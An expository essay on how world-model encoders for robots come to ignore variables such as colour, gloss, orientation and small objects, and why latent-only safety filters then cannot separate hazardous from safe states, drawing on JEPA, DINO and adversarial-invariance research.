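# Learned invariance in world models as an assumption that some variation never matters

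## How an encoder comes to ignore part of what it sees

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, usually given the actions taken. Roboticists use world models so that a robot can predict the results of its actions before it moves. Many world models work on a compressed description of the scene instead of the camera image. An encoder compresses the image into a list of numbers called the latent. Some differences between scenes leave little or no trace in the latent, so anything that uses it, such as a planner or a safety check, has to treat those scenes alike. This is harmless only if the lost differences never determine whether an action does harm. Engineers seldom write this assumption down and often make it without realizing it.

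### A robot arm and a cube

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task in which a simulated robot arm has to move a cube to a target position. The encoder, a neural network with about 5 million parameters, turns each camera image into a latent of 192 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes a latent and a proposed action and predicts the latent one step later.

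To plan, the robot needs an image of the goal, such as the cube at its target. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latents. A search procedure draws random sequences of actions, and the predictor rolls each one forward step by step. The procedure scores each sequence by the squared distance between its final predicted latent and the goal latent, then draws new candidates close to the best ones and repeats. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again. The search doesn't use the images directly, so if two arrangements of the table give the same latent, the plan can't depend on which one is real.

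LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns by predicting future or hidden latents instead of pixels. Much of the recent evidence on what information encoders discard comes from JEPAs.

### Invariance, fibres and what a camera never recorded

Let x be the state of the world, including details such as the position of the arm, the colour of the cube and the lamp overhead, and let E(x) be the latent the encoder produces when the robot observes that state. The encoder is invariant to the change from x to x′ if E(x) = E(x′). A fibre is the set of all states that share one latent. If the latent holds the position of the cube but omits its colour, the states with a red, green or blue cube at the same spot belong to one fibre. If the latent also omits the angle of the gripper, that fibre contains every combination of colour and angle.

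The notation E(x) combines two steps that *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) keeps separate. A sensor g first turns the state x into an observation g(x), and the encoder then turns that observation into a latent. If g(x) = g(x′), the latents agree whatever the encoder does, so every fibre of the combined map is a union of fibres of the sensor. The image does not record the cube's weight or a crack on its far side, so neither retraining the encoder nor adding a second one can recover them. The image does record colour, so if the first encoder drops it, a second one that reads the same image can still recover it. Which information the sensor loses depends on what counts as one observation. A single frame does not record speed, so *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues,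 2026) gives its encoder two consecutive images and the difference between them. The encoder can then either keep speed or discard it.

Two inputs rarely get exactly equal representations in practice, because the outputs of a neural encoder are continuous. Mootz and colleagues point out that practically every recorded moment gets its own latent, so they group neighbouring latents into cells and treat each cell as a unit. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) instead measure how close a representation is to invariance. They take pairs of images that differ only in one transformation, such as a rotation or a shift in hue, and divide the average distance between the paired images' representations by the average distance between the representations of any two images in the dataset. A ratio of zero means exact invariance, and a ratio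 near one means that the transformation moves the representation about as far as swapping in an unrelated image would.

A low score does not prove that the information is gone, because a small but consistent shift can still be readable. To check, researchers train a probe, a small model that tries to recover a variable from fixed latents. In a task where an agent pushes a block, Maes and colleagues probed an earlier JEPA called PLDM for the block's angle. A linear probe reached a correlation of 0.745 with the true angle, and a small neural network reached 0.972. The latents therefore held the angle, but in a form that the linear probe recovered less well. A planner that compares latents by plain distance may give little weight to a variable encoded nonlinearly in this way. A variable counts as discarded only when its value cannot be recovered at all, and a failed probe is stronger evidence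 of this when the probe is more capable.

What an encoder ignores can also change with depth. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found that information for comparing views of an object was well represented in the early and middle layers of several widely used encoders, but that most of them lost it towards the final layers. Meta's DINOv3 was the exception. An engineer who uses the last layer's output may therefore get an invariance that the network's middle layers do not have.

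### Invariances that somebody picked

The most explicit way to make an encoder ignore something is to build the invariance into its architecture. In *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car*, Gal (2021) calls an invariance "hard" when the layers themselves enforce it. Convolutions, for example, produce the same representation (with some caveats) when the picture shifts left or right. The engineer chooses a hard invariance before training, and it holds even for positions that never occurred in the training data. A "soft" invariance is learned from the data and extends only to the variation they contain. If every dog in the training photographs stands in the lower half of the frame, the model learns to ignore the dog's position within that half, but nothing guarantees that it will ignore the position of a dog higher up.

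Equivariance is closely related to architectural invariance, but it discards nothing. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) describes a world model whose encoder has a built-in symmetry, so that when the scene rotates, the latent rotates correspondingly. The latent keeps the orientation, while the prediction error stays the same across all orientations.

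Training on altered copies is much more common. DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta that several world models use as a ready-made component, learns from pairs of altered copies of one picture, with changes such as cropping or different colours. The student network receives one copy and has to reproduce the teacher network's output for the other. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) gives a short proof that, after convergence, encoders of the DINO family produce approximately the same output when a picture's colour, contrast or style changes. Call the teacher's output q and the student's p. The training loss is the cross-entropy between them, which is never smaller than the entropy of q and equals it only when p = q. Once teacher and student have converged, the loss is therefore at its minimum when all altered copies of a picture receive the same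 output.

The proof applies to the output that enters the training loss. A world model such as DINO-WM, which uses DINOv2 as a frozen encoder, takes its features from before that output, so the proof does not directly apply to them. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) reports that DINO is already strongly, though only approximately, invariant to crops and moderate geometric distortions. But when Maes and colleagues probed DINO-WM for the location of the pushed block, even a linear probe reached a correlation of 0.997. Both findings can hold, probably because DINO-WM keeps a separate set of features for each patch of the image, so the pattern across patches preserves location.

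When training uses altered copies, whoever chooses the alterations also chooses the invariances, sometimes deliberately. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra* (2026) describes altering James Webb Space Telescope images to mimic differences in observing conditions, with artificial noise scaled to the background that the telescope measured in that part of the sky. In *VINO* (2026), Yeom, Simon and colleagues wanted an encoder that ignores backgrounds, so they blanked out the background in the teacher's view and left it in the student's. The student can match the teacher only by suppressing the background.

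Often the choice is more casual. Speicher and colleagues note that researchers tend to select alterations by how much they raise a validation score. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the resulting encoders assume, for instance, that colour is irrelevant, and do badly on tasks where such assumptions are false, such as telling red cars from yellow ones. This effect can be overstated, however. *Feature Dropout* (2022) observes that hue shifts and greyscaling are standard even though many downstream tasks, such as identifying bird species, need colour, and concludes that invariance alone cannot explain why altered copies help. Still, a robot builder who downloads a frozen encoder inherits a set of alterations that other people chose for other purposes.

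When an encoder learns from captions, the people who write them decide what it ignores, without knowing that they are doing so. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learns to represent a picture and its caption as nearby points. Gal imagines thousands of dashcam pictures, all with captions about the black car ahead. Training pulls them all towards the same point, even though some show a red light, some a green one, and some a pedestrian about to step out. Gal reports very bad results from trying CLIP on red and green traffic lights, but gives no figures. Gal also concedes that a large and varied set of captions would produce a less clear-cut result than the example.

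A designer can also choose a criterion and let training determine which variables fail it. Objectives based on bisimulation merge states that behave alike for the purposes of control. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds such an objective on top of features from DINOv2 and similar encoders, so the recorded data determines which states count as alike under a definition that a person chose. Its latents are ten times smaller than those of DINO-WM and are robust to changes in the background.

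### Invariances that nobody picked

In a JEPA, the encoder produces both the predictor's starting latent and its target latent. A variable that changes unpredictably adds to the prediction error if the latent carries it, and dropping the variable removes that error. In a model that has to reconstruct the image, dropping the variable doesn't remove the error, because the variable still affects the target image.

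*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) isolated the effect with greyscale images of 12 by 12 pixels. A patch in one corner carried a single bit that changed at random from step to step, over a background that moved in a fully regular way. The bit determined which action earned a reward, but training did not use the reward. After training, a linear probe read the bit from the JEPA's latent with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When trained to rebuild the pixels instead, the same encoder kept the bit perfectly. In a variant of the task, Pendharkar made the bit gradually more predictable without changing its importance for the reward, and the JEPA's latent began to carry it.

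A JEPA may keep a variable it cannot predict if that variable helps to predict others. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that the loss selects whole sets of variables. Among the sets that fit into the latent, an ideally trained encoder keeps one whose current values carry the most information about the set's own next values. A traffic light may change at random, but its present colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off, so an encoder that keeps the cyclist may keep the light too. They tested this with a randomly changing light beside two pictures, one of which changed at every step. The more often the light determined which picture would change, the better a probe could read the light from the latent, although the light's own next colour remained random throughout. Pendharkar's result fits this account, since the corner patch helped to predict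 nothing else.

In such a case, the loss and the statistics of the recordings together lead the encoder to ignore the variable, without anyone deciding that it is unimportant. The frame rate also matters. Levy and colleagues note that a variable that barely changes between frames is very easy to predict, so a model may keep it at one time step and lose it at a longer one.

Limited capacity can also lead an encoder to ignore part of its input. Levy and colleagues used a latent of only three numbers to represent both a pair of pictures and a cycle of others in which each picture helped to predict the next. As the cycle grew from 2 to 16 pictures, the latent represented its members less and less well, though they were on average as predictable as before. At 16, it represented the unrelated pair better than the cycle. The designer sets the size of the latent, but competition among the inputs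 determines what it leaves out. Often, though, the size of the latent is not the main problem. When Pendharkar enlarged the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers, the accuracy of the probe rose only from 0.510 to 0.558.

### What regularisers against collapse leave open

An encoder trained only to minimise prediction error can do so by giving every image the same latent. The predictor is then always right, but the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse and add a term called a regulariser to the loss to prevent it. LeWorldModel's regulariser, SIGReg, projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each one. If the match holds in every direction, the latents as a whole follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with equal spread in all directions.

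This constrains the overall distribution of the latents but not which physical variables they encode. Toso and colleagues prove the point for linear systems with unstable modes, which are directions in which a small disturbance grows unless something corrects it, like the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. The state can be split into an unstable part and a stable part xₛ, which evolves independently of the unstable part as xₛ → Aₛxₛ + Bₛa under action a. Suppose an encoder ignores the unstable part and outputs z = Fₛxₛ, with Fₛ invertible. The next latent is then exactly FₛAₛFₛ⁻¹z + FₛBₛa, which a linear predictor can match without error. If xₛ has a Gaussian distribution, Fₛ can be chosen so that z is a standard Gaussian, which is all that SIGReg requires. Both terms of the loss are then at their minimum, even though the latent contains none of the unstable modes. The proof doesn't show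 that training will find this solution, but in two small simulated systems, one of them a linearised cart and pole, training did learn a badly misaligned unstable direction.

An older regulariser, VICReg, has the same gap. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) considers videos of a moving dot over background noise that stays fixed within each video but differs between videos. If an encoder copies only the noise, its latents are perfectly predictable, vary enough between videos, and have uncorrelated components. Every term of the loss therefore reaches zero, even though the latents contain nothing about the dot. In experiments, the JEPAs failed to encode the dot once the fixed noise was bright enough.

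*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison, training the same encoder and predictor on Pong with different mechanisms for preventing collapse. The probes were fairly powerful networks, and their error runs from 0 for perfect recovery to about 1 for no better than guessing the average. With SIGReg at its default weight, the probes could recover the score from the latent (0.003) but not the ball (0.999) or the bats (1.002). An inverse-dynamics loss, which requires the action taken to be recoverable from the latents before and after it, preserved the bats (0.002), which the actions control, but not the ball or the score. The paper's own regulariser, which also makes the model predict an encoding of the difference between consecutive frames, preserved all three. The latent had 192 numbers for six state variables, so it had enough room for all of them. Training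 removed information about the ball that the probe could recover moderately well (0.143) from an untrained encoder with random weights. A search over training settings reduced SIGReg's error to 0.018 for the bats and 0.163 for the ball, so whether this encoder ignored the bats depended on settings that make no reference to them.

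## The argument that any ignored variable can define a hazard

For every variable that an encoder ignores, one can describe a hazard that depends on exactly that variable. A safety filter accepts a proposed action or replaces it with a backup action, such as braking. A latent safety filter uses only the encoder's latent and the proposed action to decide, so it cannot prevent harm from such a hazard without also blocking harmless actions.

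1. An encoder E gives two states of the world, x and x′, the same latent, so E(x) = E(x′). The states differ in a variable v that the latent omits.
2. Pick an action u and define a hazard that depends on v, so that u does harm in x′ and none in x.
3. A latent safety filter has identical inputs in the two states, so it makes the same decision about u in both.
4. If the filter accepts u, it permits the harm in x′. If it refuses u, it blocks a safe action in x. Either way it errs in one of the two states.
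5. Nothing in steps 2 to 4 depends on which omitted variable v is. Anyone who relies on the filter therefore assumes that no omitted variable ever determines whether an action is safe.

Mootz and colleagues prove steps 3 and 4 as a proposition. They count an action as a hazard in a state if, after the robot takes it, the backup can no longer prevent a failure. A fibre is contaminated for an action if that action is a hazard in one state of the fibre and safe in another. Any function of the latent and the action gives the same answer for every state in a fibre, so on a contaminated fibre it is wrong for at least one state.

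A larger classifier does not help, because it is still a function of the latent and the action. The same is true of a monitor that checks the world model's prediction errors. Randomising doesn't help either. If the filter refuses u with probability q, it wrongly allows u in x′ with probability 1 − q and wrongly refuses it in x with probability q, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that even a monitor with the full history of latents and actions can miss a hidden danger that grows over time.

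The conclusion applies only to filters that rely entirely on this encoder, so it may not hold for a filter that also receives the camera image or data from another sensor. It also assumes that the two latents are exactly equal, whereas those of real encoders usually differ a little. A filter could use that difference to separate the two states, but this is hard because its threshold must fall between their scores. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between latents, the scores of two latents at distance d differ by at most Ld, which is small unless the score changes steeply.

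Step 2 is the most open to objection, because a hazard defined on paper exists only if some mechanism connects the variable to the harm. Somebody could always build such a mechanism, since anything a sensor can detect can also trigger a switch. For example, a trapdoor that opens only for red cubes would make a cube's colour relevant to safety. Nobody expects to encounter that trapdoor, but for other variables the mechanism already exists, as when water makes a floor both shiny and slippery.

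### A wet floor

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a hall whose floor is wet 1% of the time. Its encoder ignores gloss, and nothing else in the latent indicates water. If the robot drives straight across a wet floor, it slips and loses 200 minutes of work. A detour around the hall loses 1 minute. The table gives the expected loss per crossing for three policies.

| Chance that the floor is wet | Always straight | Always detour | Detour only when wet |
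|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.001 |

Only a robot whose latent includes gloss can follow the policy in the last column. Without gloss, the robot has to treat every crossing alike, and the result depends on how often the floor is wet. If it is wet 1% of the time, the robot does best by always taking the detour. It never slips, but 99 of every 100 detours are unnecessary, and its average loss per crossing is 1, compared with 0.01 if it could use gloss. If the floor is wet 0.1% of the time, the robot does best by always going straight. It then slips about once in a thousand crossings, and its average loss is 0.2 instead of 0.001.

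Let p be the chance of a wet floor, S the loss from a slip and d the loss from a detour. The expected loss per crossing is min(pS, d) if the model ignores gloss and pd if it doesn't, so the invariance adds min(p(S − d), (1 − p)d). This difference is greatest at p = d/S, here 0.5%, where it is 0.995. Below that it shrinks as the hazard becomes rarer, falling to 0.199 when the floor is wet 0.1% of the time. The ratio of the two losses, however, is 100 in the 1% case and 200 in the 0.1% case. The difference matters more to the robot's owner than the ratio.

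For many safety filters, engineers set the threshold so that the filter accepts no more than a chosen share of hazards, such as 2%, rather than to minimise expected loss. If wet floors are the only hazard, a filter without access to gloss can meet this limit only by refusing every straight crossing (or nearly every one, if it randomises). When floors are wet 0.1% of the time, refusing every crossing gives a loss of 1 per crossing, five times the expected loss from accepting them all. If the robot also meets many other hazards, the limit may give no protection against slipping, because it applies to the average over all hazards. If wet floors make up only 1% of hazards, a filter can accept every wet crossing and still meet the 2% limit.

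### The least error that an invariance can cause

The loss in the hall depends on the costs of slipping and detouring, but there is a more general bound on how well an invariant model can predict. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, derive it for models with a built-in symmetry, such as invariance to rotation. Such a model h has to give a single output c for all rotated copies of an input, while the true value f may differ between them. The average squared error of a constant c is smallest when c is the mean of f over those copies, and the error that then remains is the variance of f among them. Averaging over all inputs gives

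mean squared error of h ≥ average variance of f within each merged set.

The proof requires only that the model gives one output per merged set, so the bound also holds when each set consists of the inputs that a learned encoder maps to the same latent. In the hall, let f be the penalty for driving straight, 200 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one. If the floor is wet 1% of the time, the variance of f is 200² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 396. Any prediction of f from the latent then has a mean squared error of at least 396, regardless of network size or the amount of training data. At 0.1% wet, the bound is about 40.

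The most accurate invariant classifier gives each merged set its most common label, so its error rate is the share of cases with some other label. In the hall, a classifier that always outputs "dry" is wrong only 1% of the time, but it misses every hazard. An engineer who looks only at accuracy could easily overlook this. Squared error is more revealing here because it accounts for the size of the harm.

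Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits with a network that was invariant to quarter turns and reflections. Turning a 6 upside down gives a 9, so in theory the network should get at most 50% accuracy on these two digits and 90% overall. It reached 63% on the sixes, 76% on the nines and 92.5% overall, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. They suggest that it exceeded the limit because an upside-down 9 does not quite match a 6 in some fonts.

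### Pictures that a network cannot separate

Researchers had studied the same structure in image classifiers well before they applied it to world models. They had known since 2013 that classifiers can be too sensitive, giving a different answer when a picture changes too little for people to notice. Such altered pictures are called adversarial examples. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described the opposite failure, in which the picture changes in a way that matters and the classifier's output stays the same.

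The definition uses an oracle o, which gives the true class of any picture and in practice is a person. Let G be a classifier or one of its layers. An invariance-based adversarial example for a picture x is another picture x* with G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x). If G is an encoder and the two classes are "hazard" and "safe" for some action, then x and x* lie on a contaminated fibre.

Constructing such pictures exactly requires running the network backwards from its output to an image, which ordinary networks do not allow. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a fully invertible network, F, whose output has as many numbers as the image. A few of these numbers, z_s, are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n. They took z_s from one picture and z_n from another, and computed x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n). On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the result looked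 like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first.

The invertible network failed in this way even though it was about as accurate as standard networks of the time. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18. The researchers also found the same failure in ResNet-152, an ordinary, non-invertible network, by searching for pictures with nearly the same scores.

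"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" traces much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. This loss rewards a network for predicting the label, but not for using every feature that bears on it. The researchers added one pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard dataset, and its position indicated the digit's class. Two networks, one ordinary and one invertible, learned to classify every training image correctly. When the researchers removed the pixel from the test images, the error rate rose to 74% for the ordinary network and 57% for the invertible one. The test images still contained the digit's shape, but the networks had learned to rely on the pixel and had become largely invariant to the shape.

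Their remedy uses a second classifier trained to predict the label from z_n, while the main network is trained to prevent that prediction. This pushes information about the label into z_s, and the invertible network's error without the pixel fell from 57% to 35%. But the remedy protects only differences that the labels mark. If nobody has labelled the wet crossings in the hall, the network can leave gloss in the ignored part without penalty.

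### When robustness adds invariance

Making a classifier robust to small changes means making it invariant to them, and this can go too far. A classifier that gives the same answer for every picture is perfectly robust but useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a more realistic case, a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether it is darker or lighter than a threshold. This protects it well against faint disturbances but also erases faint strokes, so a picture that people see as a 4 can become identical to a picture of a 1.

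*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) generalised this into a trade-off. Engineers usually measure a change by a simple distance, such as the largest change to any pixel, and train the classifier to keep its answer for all changes up to some size ε. Suppose x₂ is the nearest picture to x with a different true class. The distance does not match human judgement, so another picture, x₁, can be further from x than x₂ is and still belong to the same class as x. If ε is less than the distance to x₂, the classifier may still get x₁ wrong, but if ε is greater, a classifier that keeps its answer for all changes up to ε will get x₂ wrong.

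A better distance would avoid the dilemma, but finding a perfect one is provably as hard as the classification task itself. With a perfect distance, pictures of the same class would always be nearer to each other than to pictures of other classes, so one could classify any new picture by its nearest labelled neighbour. Similarly, a rule that separated exactly the variation that matters for safety from the variation that doesn't would already be a perfect safety check, given a few labelled cases.

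To test the trade-off, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently. For each test digit, their automated method found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the test digit more like it, within a limit on how much each pixel could change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then classified the results.

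One classifier's developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, it would give the correct label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On the automated examples within this limit, the classifier agreed with people about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed only 12% of the time.

These figures follow almost directly from the guarantee. The automated method changed people's answers for 37% of the pictures, and the classifier kept the original label for 96% of them, so it could agree with people on little more than the remaining 63%. People changed their answers on 88% of the hand-made pictures, which leaves 12%. The classifier behaved as its developers had proved it would, and the error was the assumption that changes of this size never matter.

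Other classifiers showed the same pattern. On the automated examples that had changed people's answers at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. This comparison rests on few pictures, since the method succeeded in only about a fifth of attempts at that limit. But across a series of networks trained with increasing limits, agreement with people fell as the limit rose, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

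All these networks classified 99% of ordinary test digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how MNIST was prepared. Its digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, so it contains hardly any pictures that are ambiguous between two classes. Crude features therefore predict the class better than they would in general. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and small changes to an image barely affect that number. A test set from the same source as the training set has the same gaps, so it cannot reveal that the classifier ignores too much.

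### What later work changed

Later experiments have reduced the trade-off but not removed it. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a digit classifier on both kinds of adversarial example. Before this training, it correctly classified none of the pictures with small disturbances and 80% of those with a changed meaning. Training against disturbances alone raised the first figure to 89% but lowered the second to 58%. Training on both kinds at once gave a better balance, with 79% on disturbances and 71% on changed meanings, though the latter was still below the original 80%. Training on one kind after the other worked less well.

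They also found that the earlier automated method's labels were unreliable as training data, so they asked ten people to label 500 pictures instead. This does not affect the 2020 agreement figures, which already used human labels.

The problem affects colour photographs as well as handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust network using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, a standard limit that researchers often treat as imperceptible. A small study with human participants suggested that about 10% of the resulting pictures no longer fitted their original label. A classifier that gave every altered picture its original label would be wrong about those 10%.

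For a world model, the internal representation matters more than a classifier's final decision, and the evidence on robust training is more favourable for representations. Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier work on robustly trained networks, in which it was hard to find pictures of different classes with nearly the same final scores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated artificial pictures that matched the activations of a real picture at a chosen layer. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could still make some sense of the pictures that matched an early layer, but those that matched a deep layer looked like noise, and people classified them little better than chance. Of several changes to training, training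 on attacked pictures did most to reduce this difference between networks and people, but it did not eliminate it.

Robust training is not a general remedy, however. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for changes that alter a network's early representation as much as possible while preserving a later unit's response. They report that robust training, with the size of a change measured by Euclidean distance, did not make such high-level invariances easier to interpret.

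Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the size of the set of pictures that a network treats as one class. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network assigned a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They collected many such pictures and estimated the number of dimensions in which the set varies. For a standard network whose input pictures consist of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. For the most robust networks, the estimate was about 250.

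This complicates the 2020 trade-off, because it means robust networks accept a smaller set of pictures overall. The two results are compatible, since robust training can make a classifier more invariant very close to each real picture and also less likely to accept pictures that look nothing like the class.

### Existence and frequency

Most members of these enormous sets are pictures that no camera would record. The samples that Salvatore and colleagues drew looked like noise in nearly all cases, and showed recognisable animals only for a few classes of the most robust networks. So although it is easy to find two different inputs that a network treats alike, it is difficult to find two that a robot might meet.

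Many of the invariances are also specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that pictures made to match a reference image in a late layer of one network are unrecognisable to people, but reports that pictures made to match it in several networks at once can look natural. A second encoder trained differently may therefore separate some of the states that the first one merges.

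The five-step argument shows that for every invariance there is a hazard that a latent filter cannot handle. It does not show how often the hazard occurs, which can be practically never. One can calculate the rate for an example in the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues. A classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. It calculates a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates and compares the result with a threshold. An attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the other 10 coordinates, and the classifier's output will not change.

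Yet this classifier scores almost 100% on random test points. On average, a random point on the outer sphere has 2% of its squared length in the 10 ignored coordinates. If the threshold is halfway between the two radii, the classifier makes an error only when that share exceeds about 22%, which happens for fewer than one random point in 10²⁰. Random testing could not feasibly find an error, even though every point on the inner sphere has a counterpart that the classifier gets wrong.

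Comparing encoders therefore requires a measure that depends on what actually happens. Mootz and colleagues reject a worst-case measure because, when every label is either "safe" or "hazard", it reaches its maximum as soon as a single fibre is contaminated. They instead divide their cells of neighbouring latents by action and measure the overlap, which is the share of recorded safe actions that fall into the same cell as at least one hazard. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to accept none of the recorded hazards.

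The overlap measures how many safe actions such a filter gives up, but not how much harm a more permissive filter would allow. In the hall, if all straight crossings fall into one cell, the overlap is 100% as soon as the recordings include one wet crossing. It is 100% whether 1% or 0.1% of crossings are wet, although the best policy differs between the two cases. Calculating the expected loss also requires knowing how often the hazard occurs and how bad each kind of error is.

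Rare hazards can also add up, because an encoder ignores many variables at once. Suppose 50 ignored variables each independently cause an accident in one of every 10,000 crossings. Each seems negligible, but together they affect about 0.5% of crossings. With the costs from the hall example, the robot loses most from being unable to detect hazards when they occur at that rate.

### Whether the argument is trivial

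One can object that the argument proves too much, since it applies to every encoder that discards anything, and the hazard is chosen only after the encoder is fixed. It resembles the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, which state that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged over all conceivable problems. Those theorems give engineers little reason to change their methods, because real problems are not a random draw from all conceivable ones. Decision theorists have also known since the 1950s that if one source of information lacks something another provides, it is worse for some decision, and the five steps apply this result to robots.

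The objection is correct about the five steps taken alone. They give no reason to prefer one lossy encoder to another, and they do not show that any particular robot is dangerous. But a single hazard that robots actually meet is enough to justify the worry about learned invariance if it depends on something the encoder ignores, so there is no need to average over all conceivable hazards. The training methods that determine what an encoder ignores mostly take no account of safety, so they do nothing to stop it from ignoring a variable that a real hazard depends on.

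Some of these hazards are ordinary mistakes, such as confusing left with right, that occur without anyone searching for strange inputs. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a robot a control network with a built-in mirror symmetry, so that mirroring the scene also mirrored the robot's action. This suits stacking one block on another, but not sorting, where the robot has to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, whichever way round they start. If a share c of the tasks is stacking and the rest is sorting, the robot's success rate can in theory be at most 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates came close to that limit.

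*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes two hazards for a kitchen robot. Food can overheat without any sign in an ordinary colour image, and a bottle may spill or not depending on whether it is full, which the robot may be unable to see beforehand. In both cases the camera never recorded the variable that determined the hazard, so no encoder could have kept it. In the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues, the camera image did include the block that made an action dangerous, but the world model's encoder discarded it.

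## Hazards built from viewpoint, texture, lighting and small objects

How many hazards disappear from the latent, like the block in the maze experiment, depends on what today's encoders ignore. Engineers commonly treat viewpoint, texture, lighting and small objects as irrelevant, but any one of them can determine whether an ordinary action does harm. Current encoders keep a good deal of information about viewpoint, texture and lighting, though sometimes only in certain layers or in a form that later stages don't use. They keep less information about small objects. In one benchmark, a world model that solves a standard pushing task lost the position of every object on the table.

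### A load that leans towards the robot

Suppose a robot has to slide its forks under a tall stack of crates standing against a wall. The jolt from the forks does no harm if the stack leans towards the wall, but if it leans towards the robot, crates fall on the robot and anyone nearby. A stack that leans towards the camera is the same object as one that leans away, seen from the other side. An encoder that gives an object the same latent from every side therefore gives both stacks the same latent.

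Several kinds of training encourage encoders to ignore changes in viewpoint or orientation. As *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* explains, a classifier trained on category labels benefits from features that stay the same when the viewpoint changes, because the label stays the same too. DINO training uses altered copies of images, including left-right flips, so it rewards the models for treating a stack that leans left like one that leans right. CLIP's training gives more incentive to encode orientation, because captions sometimes mention it. Some engineers want the invariance. *Advances and Trends in the 3D Reconstruction of the Shape and Motion* (2025), a survey of methods for reconstructing animals from images, recommends encodings that do not change with camera position and describes DINO features as very stable under drastic changes in camera position and lighting.

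The mental-rotation study tested whether a rotated object can be told from its mirror image using an encoder's latents. Each test pair showed an object from two directions, with the object mirrored in the second picture in half of the pairs. A small classifier had to identify the mirrored pairs from both pictures' latents at one layer. The researchers repeated this for every layer of four families of encoder, using block figures, strings of text and tabletop scenes of fruit. When the block figures turned only around a vertical axis, every encoder did better than chance at some layer, but only DINOv3 largely kept the signal through its final layer. When the figures could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 succeeded, and only around layer 18.

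An encoder could pass this test by recording only whether a figure is left-handed or right-handed, and not its orientation. But when the researchers turned a block figure through a full circle, the latents from layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models traced a smooth loop that followed the angle, so those layers should also separate the two stacks. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) provides further evidence for DINOv3, whose deeper layers carried richer and more explicit information about depth in 100 indoor photographs.

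The mental-rotation result also depended on averaging the latents of all the patches in each picture. Accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers used the encoder's single summary vector instead. LeWorldModel builds its latent from this kind of summary vector, though it trains its own encoder.

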